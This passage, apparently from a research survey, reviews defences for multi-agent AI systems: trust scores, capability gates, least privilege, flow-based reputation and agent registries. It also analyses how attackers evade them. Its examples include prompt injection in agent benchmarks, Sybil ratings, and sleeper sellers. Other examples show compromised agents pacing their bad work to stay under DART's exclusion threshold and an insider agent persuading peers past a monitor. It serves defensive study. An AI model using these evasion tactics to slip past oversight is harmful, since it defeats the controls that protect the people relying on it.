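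Exposure rose with trust in every row, but 0.1 and 0.9 only represent statements in the custodian's prompt. At 0.1, the prompt stated that the custodian didn't trust the seeker at all, and at 0.9, that it trusted the seeker very much. At 0.5, the default, the prompt apparently contained neither statement. The seeker hadn't earned any trust, and no program calculated a score. For DeepSeek, most of the change came from the statement of distrust, and declaring trust added at most 8 points. Only Llama's exposure rose sharply when its prompt declared trust.

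Some of the disclosures were also reasonable. In one scenario, the warehouse is on fire and an employee needs the code to help save the gold. A custodian that trusts this employee may be right to share the code, but the strictest version of the measure counts any sensitive disclosure as over-exposure.

The experiment doesn't show the other half of the paradox, that trust helps agents get work done, because the task success rates the paper quotes for Llama (5%, 22% and 71%) are actually its over-exposure rates. The results do show that a model is unreliable at protecting a secret if a sentence about trust can change its decision. If the laboratory's planner introduced a researcher to the payment agent as "highly trusted", the payment agent might give the researcher more access than the designer intended.

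### Splitting secrets and adding a guardian

Xu and colleagues tested two defences. The first splits a secret among several custodians, so that a minimum number of them must combine their shares to reconstruct it. If three agents each held a share of the laboratory's bank password and any two shares were enough, one careless custodian couldn't reveal it alone. The second defence adds a guardian agent, which checks each reply before the custodian sends it and can allow, shorten or refuse it, or ask for verification.

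| Model and defence | OER at 0.1 | OER at 0.5 | OER at 0.9 | Average OER | AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, none | 12% | 42% | 50% | 35% | 0.0268 |
| DeepSeek, splitting | 21% | 30% | 39% | 30% | 0.0055 |
| DeepSeek, guardian | 10% | 33% | 40% | 28% | 0.0165 |
| Llama 3 8B, none | 5% | 22% | 71% | 33% | 0.0783 |
| Llama 3 8B, splitting | 15% | 25% | 38% | 26% | 0.0091 |
| Llama 3 8B, guardian | 9% | 24% | 36% | 23% | 0.0128 |

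Splitting reduced drift the most, but partly because it increased exposure at low trust. Xu and colleagues attribute this increase to the extra messages between custodians, which count as slight exposure under their measure. With the guardian, drift was higher but average exposure was lower. Drift is a poor target by itself, because a custodian that always revealed everything would have zero drift. Even with a defence, the custodians revealed too much in more than a third of the high-trust conversations.

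### Trust-Gated Capability Control

A single trust score can hide a serious weakness behind several strengths. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, respond to the paradox by keeping five scores for each agent. These cover the reliability of its claims, its behaviour, whether it keeps to its role, its social accountability and its compliance with the institution's rules. The system repeats four steps at every interaction:

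1. **Update.** A separate check for each layer passes or fails the agent, and the system updates that layer's Beta score T. Old evidence fades, and a failure counts ω times as much as a success.
2. **Discount.** If one layer depends on another, a weakness in the second lowers the first. The system multiplies T by 1 − C(1 − T_k) for each layer k that it depends on, where C is the strength of the dependence. With C = 0.5, a reliability score of 0.20 lowers a behaviour score of 0.95 to 0.57.
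3. **Combine.** The system merges the discounted scores into one, using a power mean: Φ = (Σ α T^p)^(1/p). The weights α add up to 1, and the order p is negative, which gives low scores more influence.
4. **Grant.** The agent gets a capability, such as the use of a tool, only if Φ reaches the threshold for that capability and every layer the capability requires reaches its own threshold. Otherwise the system withdraws it.

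The choice of mean matters a great deal. Suppose an agent scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20 on three equally weighted layers, and ignore the discounts. The arithmetic mean (p = 1) is 0.68. The harmonic mean (p = −1) is

3 / (1/0.95 + 1/0.90 + 1/0.20) = 0.42,

and the minimum, which the power mean approaches as p falls, is 0.20. With p = −6, the value that Nipu and colleagues use in their simulation, the result is 0.24. If a payment requires 0.6, the arithmetic mean allows it and the other three rules refuse it.

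The weights can weaken this protection. The system learns them from past failures, so a layer that has rarely caused harm gets little weight. If the layer at 0.20 had only 1% of the weight, the mean with p = −6 would be 0.43 instead of 0.24. The separate threshold for each required layer would still catch the weakness if the designer had set one.

The paper's main theorem is about an agent that behaves impeccably but has become unreliable. Suppose its behaviour score approaches 1, while a layer on which all the others depend falls to δ or below. The system then refuses every capability with a threshold above κδ, where

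κ = (smallest weight)^(1/p).

With five equal weights and p = −6, κ is 1.31. An agent with a reliability of 0.20 therefore loses every capability with a threshold above 0.26, however well it behaves.

This follows from how the mean works, and it rests on three assumptions: each layer has a noisy but informative check, the designer knows which layers depend on which, and somebody has set sensible thresholds. The first assumption is the difficult one, because the theorem starts from a low reliability score but gives the laboratory no way to discover that a researcher has become unreliable before the freezer fails to arrive.

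The only evidence comes from a simulation of one agent, without a language model. Each check was a random draw with a set chance of success. After 80 steps, the agent's chance of passing the reliability check fell from about 90% to 30%, while its behaviour stayed good. Across 400 runs, the system withdrew a high-risk capability after an average of 3.1 steps.

Such a fast response may mean that honest agents have little room for error. With ω = 3, as in the simulation, an agent that passes a share ρ of its checks settles at

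T = ρ / (ρ + 3(1 − ρ)),

which is 0.75 for a pass rate of 90%. If the other layers depended fully on reliability, the discount would lower them to 0.56, and the threshold was 0.55. Nipu and colleagues don't report how often the system would withdraw capabilities from an honest agent.

### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) also adjusts an agent's authority according to its trust score, but a high score alone doesn't authorize any action. The system places a gate between the agent and its tools. For every action, the agent must name the tool, the arguments and the purpose. The gate checks these against a written policy, along with the agent's trust score and whether any required earlier steps are complete. If everything passes, the gate issues a signed token for that one kind of action. In the sample banking policy, a payment token covers one call and expires after 30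 seconds.

The gate also checks where sensitive arguments come from. It rejects a payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted content, such as a document the agent has read. This works when the user names the recipient, but the laboratory's researchers find sellers on the open web. The laboratory would need a trusted list of sellers, or a staff member to confirm each new one.

An agent can pass a token to another agent in the same session. The recipient's token covers the same action and resource, cannot last longer or allow more calls than the original, and comes with fewer rights to pass it on. A compromised research agent can still send the payment agent a message, but the message doesn't authorize any action.

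Trust t starts at 0.8. A normal outcome closes 1% of the gap to full trust, and an anomaly removes 30% of the score:

- normal outcome: new t = t + 0.01(1 − t)
- anomaly: new t = 0.7t

Three anomalies in a row lower the trust score to 0.56, 0.392 and 0.274. The agent loses write access (the right to change anything) after the second anomaly, and the system isolates it after the third. A refused request counts as an anomaly, so an agent that probes the policy for gaps lowers its own score.

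Trust-based limits also restrict honest agents. The sample policy requires a trust of 0.8 to make a payment, and agents start at 0.8. A single anomaly therefore blocks an agent from making payments until it has had 79 normal outcomes in a row. An honest agent that triggered an anomaly in more than about one in 120 actions would have an average trust below 0.8.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of tasks with planted hostile instructions. AgentDojo has 949 attacked cases across banking, travel, Slack and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054.

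| Test and model | Attack success, without → with AgentCap | Change in tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | −5.9 points |

These are large reductions, but the planted instructions were the same with and without the defence, so no attacker adapted to it. The researchers also wrote the policies themselves after reading the descriptions of the tools and tasks. Some of the attacks that still succeeded on GPT-4o used arguments or data fields that the policy had failed to mark as sensitive or untrusted.

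The tests don't show what the trust score contributes, because none of them removed the score while keeping the other checks. Across 23 variations of the trust settings, the system isolated a misbehaving agent after one to ten anomalies and never blocked the legitimate request included in each trial. These trials are weak evidence of how the system would treat an honest agent that makes occasional mistakes over months of work.

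### Fixed least privilege

The principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, gives a component only the permissions its job needs. It requires no estimate of trust, so there is no score for an attacker to build up. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which a designer can apply it. The laboratory's payment agent could have:

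- **Tools:** access to the payment service but not to email or the web
- **Timing:** permission to pay only after the reviewer has approved an order
- **Arguments:** permission to pay only approved sellers, up to €10,000
- **Data:** a confirmation of each payment but no view of the account's history
- **Delegation:** no right to pass its bank access to another agent

The level of detail in an agent's limits makes a large difference. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used AgentDojo to measure how many unnecessary actions a defence would allow, whether or not an agent attempted them. In one task, an agent reads a landlord's notice and updates the rent payment. It needs the tool for changing scheduled payments, but an attacker could use the same tool to redirect another payment. The paper weighted each unnecessary action by its possible harm, from 1 for reading something harmless to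 27 for irreversibly sending money to a third party.

A list that specified only which tools the agent could use left 36% of this weighted excess open and would have permitted 99 of 609 attacks. A list that also specified the exact arguments left 0.2% open and would have permitted one attack. The researchers built the second list from the benchmark's own solutions, which a real designer doesn't have, and it still blocked 9% of the necessary actions. The five real defences they tested left between 8% and 30% open, depending on the defence and the model making its decisions.

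Tight permissions don't have to prevent much useful work. *Progent* (2025) restricts tool calls according to the task. With Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions, it left 10% of the excess permissions open, and the agents completed 88% of the tasks, as many as without it. Another defence, AC4A, left 11% open, but the agents completed only 51% of the tasks.

Designers can't always list the right permissions in advance. *MetaPermit* (2026) notes that fixed policies become less useful when a task requires unanticipated actions, while permissions written by a language model can vary from run to run. Letting the agent decide looks worse. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that many models choose more powerful tools than a task needs, especially after a simpler tool has failed. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), carefully written attacks got four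 models to misuse their privileges in 79–91% of cases on average, depending on how the agents planned their work.

### When adaptive permissions are worth the trouble

There is better evidence for adapting an agent's permissions to its task than to how much it is trusted. Progent can narrow permissions as the agent works, for instance by limiting a tool to the record the agent has just read. When Sharma and colleagues turned these updates off, the weighted excess rose from 10% to 16% with Sonnet 5 and from 13% to 16% with the smaller Haiku 4.5, while the share of necessary actions allowed hardly changed. But the updates depend on tool results, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in those results could loosen the restrictions.

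Adjusting an agent's permissions to its trust score makes most sense if the system learns quickly whether an action was good. A coding agent's tests may run in minutes, so a falling score can stop it before it does much more harm. The laboratory's feedback is much slower, and one large payment could empty the account before the score changes. It is also safer if the score can only reduce an agent's permissions below a fixed limit. The laboratory could cap every payment at €10,000 and lower the cap for an agent under suspicion, but never raise it for one with a good record.

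Withdrawing a permission also has to take effect before the agent acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes an agent that prepares to release software and loses its only approval before the release, but the release still goes ahead. The system therefore has to check authority when the agent acts, not only when it plans the action.

A patient attacker can exploit each kind of trust rule in a different way. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) studied a rule that lowers an agent's authority only if its score drops by more than 0.10 in one step. They simulated 100 agents whose scores worsened during a 20-step period. On average, the agents held too much authority for 0.8 steps when the drop was sudden, but for 16 to 19 steps when the same drop took 5 to 20 steps. A slower rule, which compares the score with fixed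 levels and waits for three low readings, took about 10 steps in either case.

Trust-Gated Capability Control and AgentCap both compare scores with fixed levels, so a slow decline eventually triggers them, but an attacker can stay just above the level. Under the formula for Trust-Gated Capability Control, an agent that passes every other check can fail about 21% of its reliability checks and still settle at 0.55, the threshold in the simulation. The honest agent that fails 10% of the checks on every layer gets almost the same score. Under AgentCap, an attacker that has built up its trust can make one detected attempt in every 80 actions indefinitely without falling below the level. A harmful action even raises the attacker's score if it satisfies the policy and nobody labels it an anomaly.

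Under fixed least privilege, a compromised agent gains nothing by waiting, because its permissions don't change. It can still abuse the permissions it has. For example, a compromised payment agent with a €10,000 limit could overpay an approved seller by €300 on every order without breaking a rule. A monthly spending cap would limit the total, but detecting the overpayments would require comparing the prices paid with market prices.

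## Reputation among agents that do not know each other

Fixed permissions work for agents that the laboratory runs itself. The laboratory has much less control over a seller's agent in an open marketplace, where anyone can register an agent without proving who they are. Reputation there belongs to an account, and one person can open as many accounts as they like.

### Cheap identities

In a Sybil attack, a fraudulent seller could open 200 customer accounts and use them to give itself 200 excellent ratings. Sellers can get a similar result without false identities by agreeing to give one another high ratings, known as collusive ratings.

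Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one. An agent whose Beta score has fallen to 0.3 gains from this, because a new account starts at 0.5. A marketplace can remove the incentive by starting newcomers at the bottom of the scale or by charging for new identities, but both measures also hurt honest newcomers.

### Ratings in the ERC-8004 registries

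ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of AI agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single operator controls. One registry lists agents, and another stores feedback about them. The standard went live on Ethereum in January 2026. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the entries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, about 173,000 agents and 155,000 feedback records. At most 15% of the agents on each blockchain had a valid registration file that listed a service.

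The feedback registry's one rule against self-promotion is that an agent's registered owner or operator can't rate it. An owner can get around this by opening another account. A rating typically costs between $0.0027 and $0.055 in fees, depending on the blockchain, and the reviewer doesn't have to show that it has used the agent. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the feedback included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

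Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils by tracing where each reviewer's account got its first money and flagging reviewers whose accounts led back to the same source.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Share of feedback they wrote | Rated agents with no feedback left without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

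A shared source of money doesn't prove that two accounts have the same owner. The method may flag some independent reviewers who happened to move money from the same exchange. But the reviewers' behaviour makes coordination more plausible. Large groups of flagged accounts went through many agents, giving the same scores and labels, and one account on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

Much of this feedback may be automated filler rather than advertising. For agents with both flagged and unflagged feedback, the flagged feedback typically raised an agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

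The registry's summary function averages ratings, which can be almost any number. The registry's most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought that mean to zero. Using the median would stop this attack, but it wouldn't help with the 78% of rated agents on BNB Smart Chain whose usable feedback all came from flagged reviewers.

### The Cheng-Friedman result

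According to *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026), Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation function can be Sybil-proof. A function is symmetric if an agent's score depends only on the pattern of ratings and links, not on the agents' identities. Averages of all ratings and scores in the style of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, are both symmetric, so neither can be Sybil-proof.

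An attacker can create one Sybil for every agent in the network and reproduce all the agents' ratings of each other among the Sybils. The copy of the most trusted agent then has the same pattern of ratings as the original, so a symmetric reputation function must give both the same score, and the attacker ties for first place. The only symmetric functions that avoid this are useless ones that never rank one agent above another.

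The argument assumes that new identities and the links between them cost nothing, and that the reputation function has no fixed starting point. A marketplace can therefore defend itself by charging for identities or by measuring trust from the point of view of a particular agent. In the second case, an attacker who copies the entire network, including the laboratory, still can't make the real laboratory trust the copy.

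### Trust as flow

Flow-based trust measures how much trust can travel from one agent to another through a network of links. Each link has a capacity, for example the largest sum that one agent would risk on another. Suppose the laboratory and two agents that it knows, A and B, have these links to an honest seller C and an attacker M:

| From | To A | To B | To C | To M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | €200 | €100 | – | – |
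| A | – | – | €120 | €50 |
| B | – | – | €80 | €30 |

The laboratory can calculate its trust in a seller in four steps:

1. Find a path to the seller on which every link has capacity left.
2. Send as much along the path as its narrowest link allows.
3. Subtract that amount from every link on the path.
4. Repeat until no path is left, and add up the amounts.

For C, the paths through A and B carry €120 and €80, a total of €200. For M, the two paths carry €50 and €30, a total of €80. To guarantee finding the largest total (the maximum flow) in more tangled networks, the full method also has to reroute amounts it sent earlier.

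Now suppose M creates 1,000 Sybils and gives each a link of €1 million. Every path from the laboratory to a Sybil must still use the link from A to M or the one from B to M. These two links form a cut, a set of links whose removal would separate the laboratory from the attacker. The flow can't exceed the total capacity of the cut, so no Sybil can score more than €80.

Each Sybil can still score €80 separately, so M could fill a recommendation list with 1,000 sellers that each have this score. If the links limit payments instead, and every payment uses up capacity, the 1,000 Sybils can receive only €80 in total. Both kinds of limit depend on A and B. If M persuaded A to raise its link to €500, the flow to M would rise to €230, and only the laboratory's €200 limit on A would keep it from going higher.

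### Anduin

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) turns records of past payments into ratings of this kind. Its data cover 66 million payments made over 157 days through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services. The payments totalled only $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

To rate new providers for a buyer, Anduin starts with the providers that the buyer already pays. It then finds their other customers and the new providers that those customers pay. The capacity of each link is the amount paid over the last 90 days. Suppose a buyer has paid $4 to a provider. Two other customers have paid that provider $8 and $1, and each has paid the same amount to a new provider. The maximum flow from the buyer to the new provider is 4, because all of it has to pass through the buyer's $4 link.

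This plain version often gave several providers the same score, so the version that did best multiplies the buyer's link by the number of customers who connect the two providers. In the example, this doubles the link to $8 and raises the new provider's rating to 8.

An attacker can create Sybil customers to pay its own provider, losing only the fees because it keeps the money. But flow can reach the Sybils only through payments they have made to the buyer's existing providers. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker that spends m dollars at honest providers can't get a rating above m, however many Sybils it runs.

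They tested the ratings on 813 buyers that each went on to pay a new provider, and calculated the cheapest attack on each rule:

| Rule | Buyer's actual choice ranked first | Cost of first place with all 813 buyers | Cost of a place in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Number of customers shared with the buyer's providers | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Anduin | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

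Anduin was about as accurate as counting shared customers and 23 times as expensive to manipulate. The cost, $8,259, is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in 90 days. However, an attacker could target only the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, and take first place on its list for $291. The true cost may be even lower, since the attacker might be able to use or resell the services it buys.

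The proof also assumes that no honest customer has ever paid the attacker's provider. A sleeper provider that serves customers well for a few months breaks this assumption, and it earns money while its rating rises. Payments from cheated customers also raise a provider's rating, because the ledger records payments but not whether customers were satisfied.

### AgentValve

AgentValve uses flow to decide whether a payment can go ahead, and it does take satisfaction into account. In the design by Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, the buyer's software looks for paths to the seller with enough capacity for the payment. A program on the blockchain checks the paths, makes the payment and reserves the capacity until the buyer reports on the result:

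- **Good:** the program releases the capacity and adds the value of the payment to a direct link from the buyer to the seller.
- **Neutral, or no report before the deadline:** it releases the capacity.
- **Bad:** it permanently removes the reserved capacity from every link on the paths.

In the small network, if the laboratory pays €50 to one of M's Sybils through A, only €30 is left for all the others. Zhang and colleagues ran the system with up to 10,000 Sybils, and the amount at risk never exceeded the capacity of the cut. Two simple rules that added up all positive feedback would have allowed 10,000 times as much. Because the limit follows from the mathematics, the test mainly confirms that the software implements it correctly.

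The guarantee covers the amount at risk at any moment but not the total loss over time. If the laboratory's freezer is due in six weeks but reports are due within two, the system treats the purchase as neutral and restores the capacity, so the seller can cheat the next customer. A sleeper seller can also use good reports to widen its links before it starts cheating.

Malicious buyers can misuse bad reports to destroy links between honest agents. To limit this, AgentValve lets a buyer gain capacity into the honest part of the network only by paying honest sellers, and it restricts path length. With at most six links per path, an attacker can destroy at most €5 of capacity between honest agents for every €1 it has paid.

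Such caution also blocks honest trade. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 accounts from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments. For 44 of them, no combination of paths could carry the amount. Only 50 went through, even with generous limits on the length and number of paths. In denser simulated networks, nearly all payments succeeded. The simplest payment would cost $0.04 to $0.21 in fees, which is too much for a service that charges one cent.

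### Borrowing trust between skills

An attacker can misuse a genuine record as well as a false one. Separate scores for different skills limit this, but leave little evidence behind each score. Xia and Wang studied a compromise in which each skill's score borrows evidence from related skills. The score of agent i on skill k is

R(i | k) = Σ W_kj n_ij o_ij / Σ W_kj n_ij, summed over all skills j.

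Here n_ij is the number of tasks the agent has done on skill j, and o_ij is its average result. The weight W_kj is 1 for the skill itself, β for a related skill and 0 for an unrelated one. Suppose an agent has bought two freezers, one of them successfully, and has bought pipette tips 50 times with a 96% success rate. If the two skills are related and β = 0.1, its score for freezers is (2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 50 × 0.96) / (2 + 0.1 × 50) = 0.83, compared with 0.5 from its freezer purchases alone.

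In simulations with 12 agents and four skills, borrowing helped when the agents differed a lot, had few results on each skill, and tended to be good at related skills if they were good at one. Xia and Wang measured regret, the gap in true ability between the best agent for a task and the one chosen. With one result per skill, borrowing lowered regret from 0.176 to 0.107. It made little difference when there were plenty of results and did slight harm when the skills were unrelated.

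The evidence from real agents is weaker. Xia and Wang used published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps. Choosing the best agent for each app gave a success rate of 54.2%, compared with 48.8% for the best agent overall. But they chose the agents and measured the gain on the same tasks, so the gain couldn't have been negative. With about 24 tasks per app, some of the chosen agents may have been lucky.

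The attack requires only one successful note in a note-taking app. An agent with a perfect record there and no record in a phone app gets a score of βn/βn = 1 for phone tasks, regardless of β and the number of notes n. The system then sent phone tasks to an agent that couldn't do them, and regret rose from 0 to 0.9357.

Xia and Wang tested four defences:

- **Borrowing only where the data show a correlation** failed because honest agents' results on the two apps were strongly correlated.
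- **Capping the borrowed evidence** didn't lower the attacker's score.
- **Flagging agents with a perfect record on one skill and none on the other** caught every attacker without a false alarm, but the system kept using the flagged agents. If it had excluded them, this defence should have worked too.
- **Refusing to borrow for an agent with no direct record on the skill** cut the attacker's benefit from 0.9357 to 0.

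A determined attacker can get past the last defence by failing one phone task, which gives it a direct record, and then completing enough note-taking tasks to outweigh the failure. In the test, this took 64 successful note-taking tasks. With two or more failures, the attacker did not get past the defence within 64 tasks, where the test stopped. By the formula, 128 tasks and two failures give the same score as 64 tasks and one failure.

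These burdens apply only to an attacker that can't do the target task. A compromised agent may be able to do it, and completing one phone task properly immediately gives it a score of 1. This is partly because the formula is a plain average, which gives the same score for one success as for a thousand. If the formula started from one good and one bad act, as the Beta score does, a single note would raise the attacker's phone score only to 1.1/2.1 = 0.52.

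### Cashing in a reputation

An agent with an excellent record in the relevant skill can still cheat once, keep the money and return under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyses this choice with an economic model. A longer and better record brings an agent more business, which makes the record worth keeping but also increases the amount the agent can steal.

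Suppose an agent handles €50,000 of orders a month and earns a 5% fee, or €2,500. If it stole 60% of one month's orders and spent €1,000 on a new identity, it would gain €29,000. If it then earned nothing until it had rebuilt its reputation, it would lose €2,500 a month. Ignoring interest and the cost of doing the work, cheating is profitable if rebuilding takes less than about a year. Reputation therefore deters cheating only if a new identity takes a long time to become valuable.

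A deposit that the agent loses if it cheats can make up for a weak identity. In the model, the agent deposits a share s of the business it handles. Again ignoring the cost of the work, cheating brings no immediate gain once s reaches

(θ − f − K/v) / (1 − a),

where θ is the share it could steal, f its fee, K the cost of a new identity, v the volume of business and a the cost of tying up each euro. In the example, with a = 1% a month, s is about 54%, so the deposit is about €26,800. An agent that also values its future income would need less to keep it honest. For an honest agent, tying up that much money costs €268 a month, more than a tenth of its fees.

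A deposit also requires someone to decide whether the agent has cheated, and a marketplace often has only complaints as evidence. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how mistaken complaints can lower an honest seller's reputation. In its model, an honest seller's reputation settles at 0.75 instead of 1 if 5% of satisfied customers complain by mistake, the penalty equals the complaint rate, and the seller regains 20% of its lost reputation each round. The paper's remedy is to ignore complaints up to roughly the rate that honest sellers receive, so a seller that cheats only rarely can escape the penalty.

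### The burden on newcomers

All of these defences disadvantage honest agents without a history. Under Anduin, a new provider has no rating until a customer with links to other buyers' providers pays it, and a new buyer can't get ratings at all. A specialist that moves into a related field starts without credit for its earlier work, because the system can't distinguish it from an attacker with the same record.

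AgentValve charges a new seller a non-refundable fee equal to the capacity it receives from one of several accounts that the system's designers trust from the start. A seller that wants to begin with a €12,000 freezer would have to pay a €12,000 fee. It could instead pay €100, make small sales and increase the capacity of its links through good reports, but a company that sells only freezers cannot make small sales. Deposits likewise favour sellers that already have money, including well-funded attackers that expect to get the deposit back.

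A seller could avoid some of this burden by proving which company is behind it, since a bad record would then follow the company to its next account. The proof would also give the laboratory somebody to sue if the freezer never arrived, though it wouldn't show that the seller is any good. The marketplace would need someone to check the documents, and it would no longer be open to everyone on equal terms.

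## How the defences fare against adaptive attackers and shared faults

The laboratory can't rank these defences by their published results, because the tests differ in almost everything that affects the outcome. Only some use an attacker that adapts. The tests also vary in the number of bad agents and in which harm to honest work they measure.

*DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) presents and tests a newer reputation system. The table compares that test with those of five earlier defences. In all six cases, the designers ran the test themselves.

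| Defence | Bad agents | Did the attacker adapt? | Cost to honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecMAS | 2 of 10 in one group | Yes, over 15 rounds of feedback | Little or no loss of accuracy |
| Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC) | 1 adversary and 2 weak agents of 7 | No | 91 model calls instead of 7 |
| Warm-up trust scores | 1 | Yes, by behaving well in the warm-up | Someone has to supply known answers |
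| A-Trust | 1 or 3 of 4 | No | False alarms on 7–10% of messages |
| AgentCap | None, but hostile text in the tasks | No | 3–12 percentage points fewer tasks completed |
| DART | 3 of 22 | No | No honest agent excluded |

Frozen trust scores, CP-WBFT and G-Safeguard all did much worse against attacks that took the defence into account. SecMAS held up, although its test made wrong answers easy to spot. The results on CP-WBFT and G-Safeguard came from researchers proposing a rival defence, which gave them a reason to look for failures.

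SecMAS, SAC and MiniRep were also tested with settings matched to the number of bad agents, which would not be known in a real system. If the laboratory guesses one attacker and there are three, those results do not apply.

Even the attack success rate can mean different things. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main purpose is to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Thirteen of them calculated an attack success rate, but they used different units and definitions of success. If a hijacked research agent sends the payment agent five messages per purchase, and exactly one of the five always leads to a fraudulent payment, the rate is 20% per message but 100% per purchase.

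The audit also found that only 18 of the 44 works gave an exact number of agents. Forty-two kept the membership fixed, and the other two allowed only limited creation of new agents, so there is very little evidence about teams that admit outside agents. Of the 21 works on attacks that could also succeed against a single agent, only six tested a single agent for comparison. In the other 15, it is unclear whether the group made the attack worse.

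Most of the tests described so far use maths, code or multiple-choice questions, which a program can grade. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also suits defences that learn from graded work, and the laboratory's purchases have no set of correct answers to grade against.

### DART and an attacker that counts

DART depends heavily on graded work. After every task, it gives the agent an anomaly score from 0 to 1:

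B = 0.30(failure) + 0.25(1 − quality) + 0.25(1 − verification) + 0.10(1 − skill match) + 0.10(lateness).

GPT-4o judges the quality, and a separate check, such as running a program's tests, provides the verification score. If B averages at least 0.65 over the agent's last five tasks, DART permanently excludes the agent.

Kumal and colleagues simulated 150 rounds with 19 honest agents and three malicious ones, which began to corrupt their work in round 30. DART took two rounds to exclude the agent that corrupted all its work, 11 rounds to exclude one that corrupted 70%, and 20 rounds to exclude one that corrupted 60%. The share of successful tasks fell from 100% to 87.6% during the attack and recovered to 99.8% afterwards.

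These attackers apparently didn't try to space out their bad work. Under the formula, an output that fails every check but arrives on time and suits the agent's skills scores about 0.8, while a good output scores close to 0. The average therefore reaches 0.65 only if at least four of the last five tasks were bad. An agent that spoiled exactly three tasks in every five would do as much damage as the 60% attacker, but its average would stay near 0.5 and DART would never exclude it. Kumal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attackers that know the threshold.

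A lower threshold would catch this agent but also exclude more honest ones. In a separate set of simulations, a threshold of 0.35 shortened the average delay before exclusion to 7.3 rounds but raised the rate of false exclusions to 13.2%. Thresholds of 0.55 and above produced no false exclusions, but the delay grew to as much as 15.7 rounds. Even at 0.35, an attacker could spoil two tasks in every five without being excluded.

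DART also keeps a longer-term reputation for each agent, but this has little effect on who gets the work. The system draws an agent at random, with a probability proportional to e^Φ, where

Φ = λ₁M + λ₂ρM − λ₃L.

M is the skill match, ρ is the reputation and L is the workload, and the three weights add up to 1. If the weights are equal, an agent with a perfect reputation is at most e^(1/3), or about 1.4, times as likely to get a task as an equally skilled and busy agent with a reputation of zero. Nearly all the protection therefore comes from exclusion and from the checks on each output, which kept 99.3% of the corrupted work away from other agents. If the laboratory had checks that good, a compromised researcher could do little harm.

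### One insider and three filters

*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested W-MSR, CP-WBFT and SAC against the same attacker. Three benign agents running on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, worked with one insider, which could only send messages and declare answers like any other member. In a number game, the agents had up to ten rounds to agree on one position between 0 and 20. In a debate, they discussed each of 400 multiple-choice questions for three rounds. The table shows how often the benign agents agreed in the game and what share of their final debate answers were correct.

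| Defence | Agreement in the game, no insider → insider | Correct answers in the debate, no insider → insider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% → 14% | 69% → 25% |
| W-MSR | 46% → 23% | 68% → 46% |
| CP-WBFT | 72% → 14% | 68% → 32% |
| SAC | 25% → 14% | 68% → 37% |
| Adversarial training | Not tested | 71% → 69% |

All three filters helped in the debate, but none came close to restoring the original accuracy. In the game, CP-WBFT and SAC made no difference to the insider's success, and SAC made agreement much rarer even when every agent was honest. W-MSR did best in both tasks. (It has nothing to filter in a game without an insider, so its first figure is the undefended one.)

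The guarantees of SAC and W-MSR both allow for one insider among four agents that all read one another's messages. But the receivers probably gave the insider's arguments high scores, which SAC's guarantee doesn't prevent. W-MSR's guarantee applies to agents that average the remaining numbers, and a language model may not average them.

Honest agents were in the majority throughout, and the insider won by persuading them. If the agents had voted before any discussion, the insider would have had one vote in four.

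Adversarial training changes the benign agents instead of filtering their messages. Ju and colleagues collected discussions that included the insider and trained the agents to prefer the answers they had given when the same discussions ran without the insider. The training also worked against a persuader from earlier research, raising accuracy from 43% to 68%.

This is the most promising result in the comparison, but its designers also had the most chance to tune it. The agents trained on messages from an earlier version of the same insider, and nobody retrained the insider to get around the training. In Friedkin-Johnsen terms, the training probably makes agents more stubborn. Accuracy didn't fall when there was no insider, but a better test would count how often a trained agent still accepts a colleague's correction when the colleague is right. The method also requires control over the benign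 agents' models, which the laboratory wouldn't have for a researcher from another company.

A language model monitor that read the whole debate identified the insider in only 13% of cases. It also accused an agent in 20.5% of debates that had no insider, so its accusations would be poor grounds for removing an agent.

The communication graph mattered more. In the number game, the insider had no real effect if it could reach only one benign agent, either at the end of a chain or as a leaf of a star with a stubborn hub. This agrees with the earlier finding that a compromised leaf does less harm than a compromised hub. The attack also failed against agents running on Gemma 3 12B, one of the six other models in the game.

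### Faults that agents share

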